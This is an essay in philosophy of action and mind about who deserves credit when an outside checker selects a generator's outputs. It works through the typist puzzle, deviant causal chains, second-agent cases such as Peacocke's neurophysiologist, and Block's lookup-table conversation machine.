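# Who gets the credit when an outside checker selects the outputs

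## The question: output, action and ability

Many successes depend on two parties. The generator produces candidates, such as guesses, drafts or proofs. The selector, which is outside the generator, decides which of them to use or count. A selector that decides by testing whether a candidate is correct is a checker. An editor choosing among submissions is a selector, and so is a program that tests a language model's attempts at a mathematical problem. When such an arrangement produces a right answer, it is not obvious whose success it is. Philosophers have argued about this in the theories of action, mind and knowledge, usually using invented cases.

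A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose the answer to a puzzle is the three-letter word OWL. Someone who doesn't know the answer types three-letter strings at random, while a friend who does know it watches and keeps the right string when it appears. There are 17,576 possible strings, so any single attempt is almost certain to be wrong. But after about 81,000 attempts, which take 22 and a half hours at one a second, there is a 99% chance that OWL has appeared at least once. The friend then hands it in, and the pair has, in some sense, solved the puzzle.

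Someone could get credit here for the output (producing this string), the action (solving the puzzle) or the ability to solve puzzles like this one. The typist produced the string, since she typed OWL, although the friend is the reason that OWL went into the envelope and XQJ did not. As for who solved the puzzle, she did not know that she had typed the answer until he stopped her, and he recognised it but did not work it out, at least not that day. A single success is weak evidence of the ability to solve such puzzles. To test for that ability, one would want to vary the case, for example with a new puzzle or a friend who does not know the answer.

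The last question matters most for credit in the strict sense. In that sense, crediting someone with a success means saying that her own ability explains it, not praising her or saying who owns the result. So a person can produce the right output, and even act intentionally in producing it, without earning credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) quotes Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime and still lack the ability to hit it.

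It also matters whether the friend already knows the answer. If he does, he could have typed it himself, so the typist seems unnecessary. Suppose instead that the answer opens a padlock, and the friend tries each of her strings on it. He can check answers but doesn't know the right one, so he depends on her for every candidate, although either of them could find it alone by trying every string in order from AAA.

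### What a selector can do

A selector can carry out what the generator intended. Suppose the typist has worked out the answer but has broken both wrists. She tells the friend, who decides to go along with it and types the letters. The content of the answer was complete before he did anything, and he only gets it onto the page. Philosophers of action discuss a stranger version, in which a neurophysiologist carries out a patient's intentions. They worry that the chain from the patient's intention to the movement now includes another person's intentional action.

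In the original example, the friend instead filters finished candidates. The typist had no particular string in mind as the answer, and his choices don't affect what she types next, so after he leaves the room she is as good at the puzzle as she was before he came in.

The friend could instead give feedback by marking, after each string, which letters are in the right place. If the typist pays attention to the marks, she can work out every letter by typing AAA, BBB and so on up to YYY, so she needs at most 26 strings in all. Random typing takes 17,576 on average. The friend's marks now affect what she produces, and she keeps some of what he contributed after he has gone, even if it is only the answer to this one puzzle.

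These roles are the easiest way to compare the harder cases, because the selector contributes at a different point in each. Some cases will combine roles, as when a person filters a machine's replies and may later use the rejected ones to retrain it.

A dispute in the philosophy of biology helps clarify what a filter explains. Elliott Sober argued that natural selection explains only how traits arise and spread in a population, not why an individual organism has the traits it has. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch 2012) reconstructs his argument. In it, an organism has trait G, and its parent reproduced because selection favoured G over an alternative, B. If selection had favoured B, the parent would have had either no offspring or offspring with the same traits as its actual ones. Either way, this particular organism would not have had B. Sober concluded that selection does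 not explain why it has G rather than B. He compared selection to a sweet tooth, which explains why a diner gets dessert but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream.

Birch objects to the test this argument relies on. Under that test, a factor explains why one outcome happened rather than another only if changing that factor would have produced the other outcome. A traveller might be stuck in London on the way to Paris because there are leaves on the line and the train drivers are on strike. Clearing the leaves alone would not have got the traveller to Paris, and neither would ending the strike alone, so by the test neither explains the failure to arrive, which is absurd. Birch then uses a better test to argue that past selection can help explain an individual's traits after all.

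The objection seems right, but it changes little in the case of the friend at the typist's shoulder. He looks at a string only after its letters are on the page, so nothing he does can help cause it to read OWL. He does explain why the string they hand in is correct. Natural selection is more complicated, because the survivors of one round are the parents of the next. In that respect it is closer to feedback than to a single pass of sorting.

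The typist is also an extreme case because she produces her candidates blindly, which few generators do. In a 1908 passage that appears in Brain Pickings' *French Polymath Henri Poincaré on How the Inventor’s Mind Works, 1908* (2012), the mathematician Henri Poincaré recalls having said that to invent is to choose, but adds that the word suggests a purchaser examining samples one after another, and a lifetime would be too short to examine them all. He thought the sterile combinations never come to the inventor's mind. If so, a capable generator does a good deal of the selecting before any outsider sees a candidate. A friend who picks the right string from an expert's five guesses does much less of the selecting than one who picks it from 81,000 random strings, even though he checks each string the same way.

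### Action, and the nervous climber

Whether the typist solved the puzzle depends partly on what makes a piece of behaviour someone's action. The usual answer is the causal theory of action, according to which an intentional action is behaviour that the agent's intention causes in the right way. Older versions have a desire and a belief in place of the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* treats this as the standard theory in contemporary philosophy and traces it to Donald Davidson's work.

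On Davidson's view, one event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who turns on a light may also alert a burglar by doing so. She did both things in a single event, but she intended only to turn on the light. Similarly, the typist intentionally typed a string. She also typed the answer, in the sense that the string was the answer, but she did not intend to type OWL when she hit those keys.

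Most of the trouble with the theory lies in the phrase "in the right way". In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that he could do this by loosening his grip, and the thought unnerves him so badly that his hands go slack and the other man falls. His wish caused the result he wanted, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which an agent's attitudes cause a matching result, but so irregularly that the result is not an intentional action. Replacing the wish with a firm intention does not solve the problem. Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that the climber could form the intention to let go immediately and then lose control of his hands because of it.

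Causal chains can also go astray later on. Roderick Chisholm imagined a nephew who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Daniel Bennett's example, a gunman misses his victim by a wide margin, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. Keil explains how these cases differ from the climber's. The gunman at least pulled the trigger intentionally, but the climber did not intend the loosening under any description, so he performed no action at all. The typist is more like the gunman, since nobody doubts that she acted, only whether solving the puzzle is among the things she did.

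We could call a chain deviant when it departs from the agent's plan. Jerome Shaffer proposed a similar condition, that where an end requires some means, the agent must bring about the means intentionally too. The nephew's case would then count as deviant because he had not planned to do it with his car on that stretch of road. Keil replies that every course of events departs a little from what the agent expected, usually without making the action any less intentional, and that plans don't cover every detail anyway. The typist's case raises a different problem. If she and the friend agreed on the method beforehand, everything went to plan, including the long wait. Someone who still hesitates to say that she solved the puzzle must have another reason, perhaps that the friend's own choice intervened, or that she has no ability to solve such puzzles.

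Alvin Goldman wanted to leave it to science to spell out the "right way", because a full account of how wants and beliefs lead to action would need a great deal of neurophysiology. Keil doubts that any science could supply the distinction. People want a medicine's effects and don't want its side effects, and that is the only difference between them. Keil thinks that normal and deviant chains likewise differ in no physical property. He sides with Davidson, who despaired of ever spelling out the right way. This is a minority position among causal theorists, most of whom, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accept that the problem is a serious philosophical one and have kept proposing solutions. Two of them, Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop, had to decide what to say about a chain that passes through a second person.

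### Ability

An ability is a kind of power, and a power can be present without being used, as when a person sitting still is able to walk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two restrictions. Only agents have abilities, so a glass has a disposition to break when struck but no ability to break. Abilities are also powers to act, so speaking French is an ability but merely understanding it is not.

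If only agents have abilities, it is unclear whether machines can have them. The encyclopedia's entry on agency describes two views. On the first, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it yields good predictions, so there is no obvious obstacle to calling an artificial system an agent. On the second, the system must have the right kind of internal representations, and whether an artificial system could be an agent is then far from clear. We can avoid having to settle this first by using "ability" in a looser sense, to mean a power to succeed reliably at a kind of task in suitable conditions. Someone who thinks that only agents have abilities can still ask whether a machine has that power.

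The simplest theory is the conditional analysis, which holds that a person S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to. It gets many everyday cases right. The standard objection comes from Keith Lehrer, who imagined being offered a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls and having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. The conditional is true of him, since he would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to take one because he cannot bring himself to choose it.

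The typist example shows another weakness in the conditional analysis. Suppose she is willing to type for a day and the friend is sitting beside her. If she tried to solve the puzzle, it would very probably get solved. If that counts as her solving it, the analysis implies that she is able to solve it, and it doesn't separate her own power from the help she gets.

The opposite problem arises when a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. It is false that she would have made it if she tried, yet she surely can make putts like that. One reply distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is far from any court, without racquet or ball, has the general ability to serve. When she is on the service line with her equipment, she also has the specific ability, because nothing prevents her from serving. On this reply, the golfer keeps her general ability and lacks only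 the specific one on that occasion.

The typist does not fit the same scheme, because her friend contributes knowledge and a racquet does not. Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities is more useful here. A person's narrow abilities depend only on her internal constitution, while her wide abilities also depend on her surroundings. Anything the typist can do only when her friend is there is at most a wide ability, and it remains open whether a wide ability that includes another person's knowledge is hers in any sense that earns credit.

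Kenny's second example is close to the typist's situation. Given a pack of cards (face down, presumably), he can pick out on request a card that is either black or red, but he cannot pick out a red one on request. Similarly, the typist can always type a string that is either right or wrong. If someone who can see the faces passes on only the red cards, red cards will arrive on request, although Kenny picks as he did before.

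More recent theories replace the single conditional with a success rate. In a simplified version of Romy Jaster's view, someone has the ability to do A if she does A in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. Whether the typist has the ability therefore depends almost entirely on which situations are relevant. She succeeds about once in 17,576 attempts when she is alone and has one string to hand in, but with the friend beside her and a day to type, the right string gets handed in 99 times out of 100.

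## A neurophysiologist who carries out a patient's intentions

The friend gets involved only after the typist has finished typing. Philosophers of action have worried more about a second person who gets involved earlier, between an intention and the bodily movement that carries it out. Their standard example comes from Christopher Peacocke's book *Holistic Explanation* (1979).

A patient intends to raise her right arm. A neurophysiologist reads the intention from the state of her brain, decides on this occasion to carry it out, and works out which motor impulses the movement needs. He then stimulates her efferent nerves, which carry signals from the brain to the muscles, and her arm goes up exactly as she intended. Peacocke thought that raising the arm was not her intentional action.

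This is awkward for the causal theory of action, because her intention caused the movement and the movement matched it. The case also meets the sensitivity condition, which Peacocke and others had added to the theory to rule out deviant chains. It requires behaviour to vary with the detailed content of the intention that causes it. Davidson's nervous climber fails it, since his hands would presumably have gone slack in the same way if he had intended to loosen only the left one. But if the patient had intended to raise her left arm, or her right arm only to shoulder height, the neurophysiologist would have read that intention and produced that movement.

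The condition has to require that behaviour match the person's intentions, as well as regularly depend on them. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, objects that Peacocke's version would also cover someone whose body always did the exact opposite of what she intended, because her behaviour would still depend lawfully on her intentions. But requiring a match would not help with the neurophysiologist case, where the patient's behaviour already matches the patient's intentions.

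Perhaps the trouble is that the neurophysiologist is unreliable. He steps in "on a particular occasion", and the patient could hardly count on him tomorrow. But Peacocke gave a reason to doubt this. He imagined a substance that is in someone's brain by luck and keeps her neural messages from getting scrambled. While it is there, she acts intentionally. Similarly, Pears observed in *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions* (1975) that someone whose motor nerves were almost gone would seldom manage to clench his fist, but would do it intentionally when he succeeded.

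Pears had also described a forerunner of Peacocke's case. A gunman is about to shoot, unaware that an accident has cut the nerve to his trigger finger. Just then, a flash of lightning induces a current in the nerve beyond the cut, and the finger moves as he intended. He obviously didn't move it. Pears then replaced the lightning with a physiologist who always observes the impulse on one side of the cut and reproduces it on the other. Although this route is perfectly reliable, Pears still denied that the movement was the gunman's intentional action.

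Pears also did not think that the abnormal route explained this. A prosthetic device that bridged the cut would be abnormal too, yet the patient could act by means of it. He called such a device an action-aid, by analogy with a hearing aid. He argued that the physiologist and his apparatus are not an action-aid because the apparatus is not regularly attached to the patient's body and because it works only through the physiologist's own agency. The first reason seems weak, since someone could bolt the apparatus to the patient's arm without changing much, which leaves the physiologist's agency.

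### The exclusion clause

Peacocke added the same thought to his theory as a further condition. He required that nobody else's intentions form a link between what the agent intends and how her body moves. We can call this the exclusion clause. It excludes what we will call second-agent chains, which run from one agent's intention to the matching behaviour through a second agent's intentional action. John Bishop later coined the word "heteromesial" for such chains.

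Peacocke's clause applies only to basic actions, the ones a person performs without doing something else in order to perform them. For example, a woman switches on a lamp by moving her finger, and moving her finger is normally a basic action. If she asks a friend to post a letter and he does, a chain runs from her intention through his, but nobody doubts that she acted when she asked him.

The idea behind the clause is that agents originate their own actions. Myles Brand had a similar idea in *Intending and Acting* (1984), where he wrote that "no one can perform someone else's action". Other people can cajole, coerce or even hypnotise someone into acting, but if she acts, the action is hers. Brand's principle is hard to deny, but it doesn't settle Peacocke's case. The neurophysiologist acts when he stimulates the nerves, and the dispute is about whether the patient acts too. Brand's principle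 leaves open that she might, since two people's actions can have the same result, as when they push a car together.

The idea of an originator is no more decisive. Pears thought that if an experimenter stimulated someone's cortex and so set off the event that normally initiates a movement, the person would still be the originator of an intentional action. In a sense the experimenter would be its originator too, and Pears admitted that this puts a great strain on the concept. So on his view the action is no less the subject's own if an outsider starts the process, but it is if an outsider takes over a later stage. That may be right, but the word "originate" hardly explains why.

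Jesús Aguilar, in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, considers the exclusion clause arbitrary. It rules out by stipulation a kind of case we can easily conceive, with no explanation of what is wrong with it. It also fits badly with the rest of the causal theory, which otherwise allows a causal chain to pass through actions as readily as through wires and nerves. A defender of the theory could drop the clause and say that the patient did raise her arm. Aguilar mentions this option but rejects it because strong intuitions count against it. Those intuitions seem weaker, though, if the neurophysiologist has served the same patient for thirty years and has never refused her.

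### The assistant who holds the wires

Bishop's *Natural Agency* (1989) contains an example that makes the clause look too broad. A patient depends on a prosthetic device that is partly outside her skull. Its wires break, and an assistant holds the ends together until someone can solder them. Until then, her intention moves her arm only because of what the assistant intentionally does. Yet she surely raises her arm, as she did the day before. It would be odd if her agency stopped when the wires broke and returned when the solder set, since the same current flowed through them while the assistant held them.

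Bishop thought that the two cases differ in who has control. Once the patient has formed her intention, it is "entirely up to the second agent", the neurophysiologist, to produce the movement. He pre-empts her direct control over her body and leaves her with indirect control at best. Bishop added that this remains true even if the neurophysiologist makes it a general policy to match her intentions, because the movement is still up to him. The assistant, in contrast, is only part of the mechanism through which she controls her own arm.

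But the assistant could let go if he disapproved of what she was about to do. So the power to stop her can't be enough for pre-emption, and Bishop needed to say what else the neurophysiologist has.

His answer appealed to feedback. Most actions take time, and the agent adjusts them along the way. Someone lifting a full cup of tea relies on information from her muscles and joints to keep it level. While the assistant holds the wires, this information can reach the patient's brain as usual. When the neurophysiologist takes over, the information goes to him, if to anyone, and he makes the corrections. Some control system is matching her movements to her intention, but she is not regulating them.

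Aguilar quotes the analysis that Bishop arrived at. Slightly simplified, it says that someone performs a basic action intentionally in just those cases where two things are true:

1. She intends to perform that basic action.
2. Her intention brings about the behaviour that the action consists in, through a mechanism that meets the sensitivity condition. If this mechanism uses feedback, the signal returns to her own central mental processes "if to anyone's".

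The last three words allow feedback that reaches nobody's mind, such as a reflex loop through the spinal cord, but rule out a signal that reaches another person's mind and not hers. Bishop called this addition the "Final Breakthrough" because he believed it completed a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for basic intentional action.

### Blinks, relays and mirrors

Magill's counterexample is a blink, which, as Bishop noted, is over too quickly for feedback to guide it. Suppose the neurophysiologist detects the patient's intention to blink and triggers the impulse. The mechanism is sensitive to the content of the intention, and the feedback requirement doesn't apply because there is no feedback to route. Bishop's analysis therefore counts the blink as the patient's own action, even though the neurophysiologist pre-empted her just as he did when he raised her arm. This seems to refute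 the claim that the conditions are sufficient, unless Bishop is willing to give different verdicts on blinks and arm movements.

Aguilar's main objection is that the neurophysiologist could relay the feedback. If he receives the signals from the patient's arm and passes them on to her brain, the information reaches both of them. This satisfies the analysis, but he keeps all his power over her arm. Bishop might reply that a second person cannot carry feedback on the patient's behalf. But Bishop already allows the assistant to bridge the gap from her brain to her arm, and it is hard to see why the assistant couldn't also bridge it in the other direction.

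Aguilar also imagines feedback from outside the body. The patient watches mirrors and fake images that she takes to show her own arm, and she tries to steer the arm by what she sees. If the arm happens to move as she intends, she has received feedback, but from the wrong source, and the match is an accident. T. I. Nielsen produced a similar illusion in a 1963 experiment, in which people unknowingly watched someone else's hand move exactly as their own did and came to believe strongly that they were seeing their own hand.

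The mirror case is less convincing than the relay. Aguilar stipulates both that the mechanism meets the sensitivity condition and that the match is accidental, which are hard to reconcile. If the agent's arm would have moved differently had she intended something different, it is not much of an accident that it moved as she intended. Still, the example shows that Bishop would need to say where feedback must come from. Aguilar expects this to raise the same sort of problem, since information can also reach someone by a deviant route.

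With relays running both ways, the patient and the neurophysiologist begin to look like a single larger agent that forms intentions in one brain and uses the other to carry them out. Bishop can't simply reject this description by drawing the agent's boundary at the patient's skin, because he treats agents as functional systems whose control can extend through mechanisms, including a prosthetic device outside the skull. If the pair is one system, feedback to either person returns to the same agent, just as feedback to either half of a brain does.

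Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, suggests that two people form a collective agent only if the combined system works towards the first person's goals or towards goals they have agreed on. By this standard, a patient who hires the neurophysiologist and explains what she wants may well form a collective agent with him, but a patient who doesn't know he exists does not.

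### Dependence, route and ownership

Magill handles the assistant differently and leaves the exclusion clause unchanged. The patient's movement depends on the assistant's intention to hold the wires, but the causal route passes through the wires, not through that intention. In Peacocke's case, the route does pass through the neurophysiologist's intentions.

A rough way to apply the distinction is to ask whether the second agent has to decide which movement to produce. The assistant can hold the wires without knowing whether the patient is about to wave or throw a plate, but the neurophysiologist has to know because he picks the impulses. This also deals with the blink and the relay, since he picks the impulses in both. The distinction is therefore probably a better guide than feedback to who is acting. It does not answer Aguilar's complaint, however, because we still don't know why a route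 through another person's intentions should matter.

Stout (2007), in *Two ways to understand causality in agency*, offers a possible explanation. In his example, the wind blows a window open, the window hits the button on a tumble dryer, and the dryer dries the washing. The wind caused the washing to be dry but did not dry it, because the drying mechanism belonged to the machine. Stout thinks agency works similarly, so that an action belongs to whoever embodies the mechanism that produced it. For an intentional action, that mechanism must tend to bring about whatever the goal requires.

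Stout applies this to an example of Robert Audi's. Tom intends to look at his watch to cut a conversation short. Ann, who likes to think that she makes people do what they would have done anyway, presses some buttons, and Tom looks at his watch when and how he was intending to, without noticing anything. Stout says there is plainly agency here and the only question is whose. He answers that Tom's body has become part of Ann's mechanism.

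Stout admits that he has not explained what it is to embody a mechanism, so his answer partly restates the problem. But it suggests testing each case by imagining that the two people want different things. If Tom changes his mind at the last moment and Ann presses the buttons anyway, Tom will still look at his watch, which is good evidence that the mechanism was hers. If Peacocke's patient changes her mind, a neurophysiologist who is still following her intentions will change the movement too, so his case is less clear than Ann's. He could stop following them, but as long as he doesn't, the patient's intention determines what her arm does.

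Joshua Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, proposes a solution to causal deviance that doesn't appeal to ownership. He holds that behaviour has the right kind of cause if it falls within the agent's normal range and results from the causal pathways that normally produce her successes, across a large and well-chosen set of possible circumstances. A golf shot that reaches the fairway by bouncing off a tree fails this test, because golfers do not normally succeed that way. A movement produced by Peacocke's neurophysiologist, who steps in only once, should fail for the same reason. But Pears's physiologist reproduces the impulse every time, so the route through him is the normal one for his patient, and on Shepherd's account the movements seem to count as hers. Success-rate theories of ability had much the same problem with the typist.

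### Manipulators and their devices

Buckareff thinks that the neurophysiologist deprives the patient of intentional agency itself, not only of freedom. Someone who hands over money at gunpoint acts unfreely but still intentionally. On this account, a person exercises intentional agency only if she acquires the intention herself, in response to reasons, and then guides the process until she has carried it out. Peacocke's patient acquires her intention in this way but does not guide the process that carries it out. When another agent's powers enter the process, it becomes a different kind of process, much as an antidote turns a poisoning into a failed poisoning.

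The second agent does not have to share the first agent's exact intention. In one of Buckareff's examples, Maria intends to donate to Oxfam, and Mary, a neuroscientist, intervenes to make sure Maria donates to some famine relief organisation or other. The money goes where Maria wanted, but Buckareff still regards this as a deviant second-agent chain.

The second agent does not have to be present, either. Suppose a surgeon implants a device that executes the patient's intentions when they align with the surgeon's. The device has no intentions, so the exclusion clause, read literally, does not apply to it. Buckareff holds that the device undermines the patient's agency anyway, because it implements its designer's intentions by proxy.

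If this applied to every device with a designer, nobody could act with a prosthesis. Buckareff replies that an ordinary prosthesis takes over a role that living tissue would otherwise play in the agent. The difference seems to depend on whose goals the device serves. Likewise, Buckareff compares neuroscientists to a reliable prosthesis if they have pledged always to help a person achieve his goals, whatever their own may be. He says that they and the person share responsibility for what the person decides. It is not obvious how to reconcile this with Bishop's remark that a policy of matching the patient's intentions changes nothing. One possibility is that a neurophysiologist can adopt such a policy in secret and drop it when he likes, whereas a pledge may create a joint project. Buckareff does say that a second agent's powers undermine agency particularly when the first agent is not knowingly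 cooperating.

Buckareff mainly wants to answer Derk Pereboom's argument that people are not morally responsible for their decisions if determinism is true. In Pereboom's first case, neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum starts to deliberate about murdering Ms White. This makes his reasoning more selfish and guarantees that he will decide to kill her, and he seems not to be responsible. In the second case, the neuroscientists only programme Plum when they create him. In the third, a strict upbringing makes him selfish, and in the fourth he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. If none of these changes makes a relevant difference, Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. Buckareff replies that the fourth case has no second agent, whereas in the first, Plum's path from intending to make up his mind to intending to kill runs through the neuroscientists'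 intentions, so Plum made no decision at all. Buckareff thus treats a button that tilts someone's reasoning like an electrode that moves his arm. Pereboom would object, since he describes Plum's agency as intact, and Pears's view of the stimulated cortex gives him some support. Buckareff also concedes that Pereboom might be able to start from the second case, but thinks that the argument gets its intuitive force from the first.

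### A veto over finished work

An editor or a proof checker has a simpler role than any of these interveners, since she only accepts or rejects what someone else has produced. Magill describes a similar case, in which an intervener installs a circuit-breaking switch between a person's intentions and her movements and sometimes uses it to censor what she does. Magill sees no reason to call the behaviour that the intervener permits deviant. A prisoner in handcuffs still acts when she does something that the handcuffs allow.

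The censor, like the neurophysiologist, may have to know what the person intends, but he uses this knowledge only to decide whether her signal goes through. The signal, with all the detail of the movement, is still hers, so the route does not pass through his intentions in the way Peacocke's clause forbids.

Buckareff's device executes only the intentions that suit its designer. It looks much like an automatic version of this switch, but Buckareff and Magill reach opposite verdicts. Both could be right if the device generates the movements itself and the switch only lets them through. If the device is only a switch, Magill has the better case. Some cars, for example, have a lock that prevents them from starting until the driver passes a breath test for alcohol. The lock carries out the intentions of whoever required it, but a sober driver who turns the key still starts the car intentionally.

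A selector who judges finished work comes in later still. By the time an editor reads a novel, the writer's fingers have already done what she wanted. Neither the exclusion clause nor Bishop's condition gives any reason to deny that she wrote the novel, or that the typist typed her strings. If the typist loses the credit because of her friend's part in the puzzle, it is not because his choice deprived her of agency in typing.

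The typist fails the sensitivity condition if it is extended from movements to results. The novelist meets it, because if she had intended a different ending, the editor would have received one, and anything he published unchanged would have followed her intentions in detail. The typist's strings did not depend on the puzzle's answer. If the answer had been ELM, she would have typed the same strings, and the friend would have handed in a different one. In Stout's terms, the mechanism that produces what the puzzle requires is the friend's, or at least runs mostly through him.

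The feedback condition does not extend so well to finished work, where it matters much more whether the producer uses feedback while making the thing than whether she hears the verdict. The novelist may never hear the editor's verdict, perhaps because she has died, but the novel is no less hers. The typist could hear "wrong" after every failed string, but if she went on typing at random, she would be no closer to having worked out the answer.

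Whether a veto pre-empts the producer depends partly on how much there is to reject. The person with the switch in her nerves might be a beginner at chess, and the censor a grandmaster. Each time she forms an intention to make a move, he blocks it unless the move is good. By Magill's reasoning, she intentionally makes every move that gets through. But she now wins games that she couldn't win alone, and her own skill doesn't explain why. The censor largely controls the game, even though he hasn't pre-empted any single move.

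If the typist offers one string, her friend can only accept or reject it. If she offers five different ones, his choice among them carries at most about 2.3 bits of information. If she eventually types all 17,576 three-letter strings, he can get any one he likes by rejecting the rest. His choice then carries about 14.1 bits, which is all the information a three-letter string can hold. She still typed every letter, but he determines what they hand in as much as if he had typed it himself.

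Whether the selector uses discretion or follows a fixed rule makes little difference to the producer's agency. If an editor's whims and a printed list of requirements would reject the same manuscripts, the surviving ones are equally their writers' work. Pears and Bishop thought that regularity didn't preserve the agency of the neurophysiologist's patient, and for a similar reason an editor's whims don't undermine the novelist's. A fixed rule can matter in another way, because a writer who knows it can aim to meet it. Meeting it may then be part of what she intends and is able to do, whereas acceptance by a capricious editor is closer to luck.

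Pears's distinction between specific and general intentions helps show what the designer of a fixed rule contributes. Someone who buys matches from a vending machine specifically intends to get matches, but intends only in general to set off whatever happens inside the machine to deliver them. The maker of a padlock knows its combination and can specifically intend that OWL should open it. The designer of a program that checks answers may know only how to test them, and so intends in general that whatever passes should get through, without having OWL in mind. Buckareff's idea of a proxy therefore fits the two cases differently. A rule that lists the acceptable answers carries its author's choice of them, as does a machine whose programmers fixed its replies in advance, while a rule that only tests for correctness leaves someone else to find the answers.

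## Programmers who choose a machine's every reply

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that can hold an hour's sensible conversation by looking up each reply in a list. Its programmers chose everything on the list before the conversation began. If Block is right about the machine, it has no intentions of its own for the programmers to carry out or pre-empt, so Peacocke's exclusion clause does not apply. The dispute is over whether the machine deserves any credit for its replies.

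Block wanted a counterexample to a view that grew out of the Turing Test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. A machine might pass once by luck, and some judges are gullible, so Block first made the view as strong as he could. In the stronger version, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever.

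### Making the list

The programmers start with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour or less. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but their number is finite because a keyboard has a limited number of keys. The programmers keep each string that reads as a conversation in which the second party's lines are all sensible. They can be lenient, so nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the first party types "Let's see you talk nonsense".

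After that, the machine only has to search. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types the next sentence in it, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one of those and types the fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

The list would be absurdly long. Suppose the two parties exchange 100 sentences of 20 words each, or about 12,000 keystrokes. With 26 letters and a space bar, there are 27¹²⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, or about 10¹⁷²⁰⁰. Block estimated how many of these strings consist of meaningful sentences. The psychologist George Miller had put the number of grammatical 20-word sentences at around 10³⁰, and Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of these make sense. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 such sentences,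 while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ particles. The 10¹⁵⁰⁰ figure is very rough. It includes many strings that aren't sensible conversations, and it omits the gibberish a judge could type, which also needs a reply.

A smaller version of the machine stores a tree. The programmers supply one reply to each thing the judge might type first, then one reply to each thing the judge might type next, and so on. If the judge makes 50 remarks, with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each, the tree still contains 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

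Making the original list takes no judgement, because a simple program could produce it by counting through the strings in alphabetical order, just as the typist could reach OWL by starting from AAA. The programmers supply all the judgement when they throw strings away, keeping about one in 10¹⁵⁷⁰⁰ on the figures above.

Block's programmers are a large and clever team who use imagination as well as judgement, and they might decide to give the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. In the tree version, they compose the replies themselves. But once every possible string is on the list, it makes little difference whether they compose a reply or recognise it. Either way, their choice supplies all the information in it, as the friend's did once the typist had typed all 17,576 strings. Composing and recognising take different talents, though. Plenty of people can recognise a good pun that they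 could never have thought of, and a complete list would let them give the machine such puns.

The machine's only choice is a random pick among the strings that are left. This determines which sensible reply the judge gets, but not whether the reply is sensible, because the programmers have already removed the strings that aren't.

### Whose intelligence the judge meets

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits is its programmers'. The first claim does not depend on the second. In a footnote, he imagines an identical machine created by a cosmic accident. It would converse just as well, but he thinks it would be just as unintelligent, because it would process information in the same elementary way. Nobody would get credit for that machine's puns. The programmers of the original machine therefore get credit because they kept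 the strings they judged sensible and dropped the rest, not simply because the machine deserves none.

It may still be unclear which human deserves the credit. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calls the machine a conduit for the intelligence of Aunt Bertha, whereas Block had credited the programmers. Both could be right, about different machines. Aunt Bertha deserves the credit if the programmers wrote down things she actually said, but if they made up what she would have said, the credit is theirs, just as Jane Austen gets the credit for Elizabeth Bennet's jokes.

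People can be conduits too. Someone who knows no Chinese could memorise replies in it, and Block thinks a man with a photographic memory and no other gifts could carry on a brilliant philosophical conversation if a team of philosophers supplied the lines. He also tells an apparently true story about a man who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black on one board and White on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. The man is bound to score one point out of two, which is better than most people would do, but the grandmasters are really playing each other.

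These examples are a problem for the loose definition of ability as a power to succeed reliably at a kind of task, because Block's machine has that power. The power would even count as a narrow ability in Vihvelin's sense, since the tape is inside the machine and the programmers may all be dead. If credit went to whatever contains the power, the machine would get the credit.

Specifying the task more carefully probably solves the problem. If the task is to produce the right line on cue, the man with the photographic memory succeeds through his own remarkable ability. If the task is to say something intelligent about free will, he succeeds because the philosophers knew what to say. Similarly, the machine's search explains why the reply on the tape reaches the judge, but the programmers' choice of that reply explains why it is a good one.

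### A machine too big to build

Nobody could build Block's machine in anything like our universe. Block thought this didn't matter, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

Shieber, who traces the idea of the machine to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, accepts that Block is right in principle. But he thinks the machine's size matters when we want to know what produced an actual conversation. A machine that only memorises needs an entry for every possible conversation. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of entries needed. Shieber generously allows the universe a storage capacity of 10²⁰⁰ bits, which is a little less than 2⁶⁷⁰. A memorising machine the size of the universe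 would therefore run out of entries after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If he has underestimated the capacity by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the machine would run out after about four minutes.

A smaller machine might still have the right entries for one particular conversation by luck, so Shieber adds an argument about sampling. If a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible sequences of remarks, the chance that it will respond sensibly to more than 75 out of 100 randomly chosen sequences is at most about 1 in 500. The chance falls to around 1 in 10²⁷ for more than 750 out of 1,000. He returned to the subject in a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), which introduces a later paper arguing that no memorising machine can pass the Turing Test.

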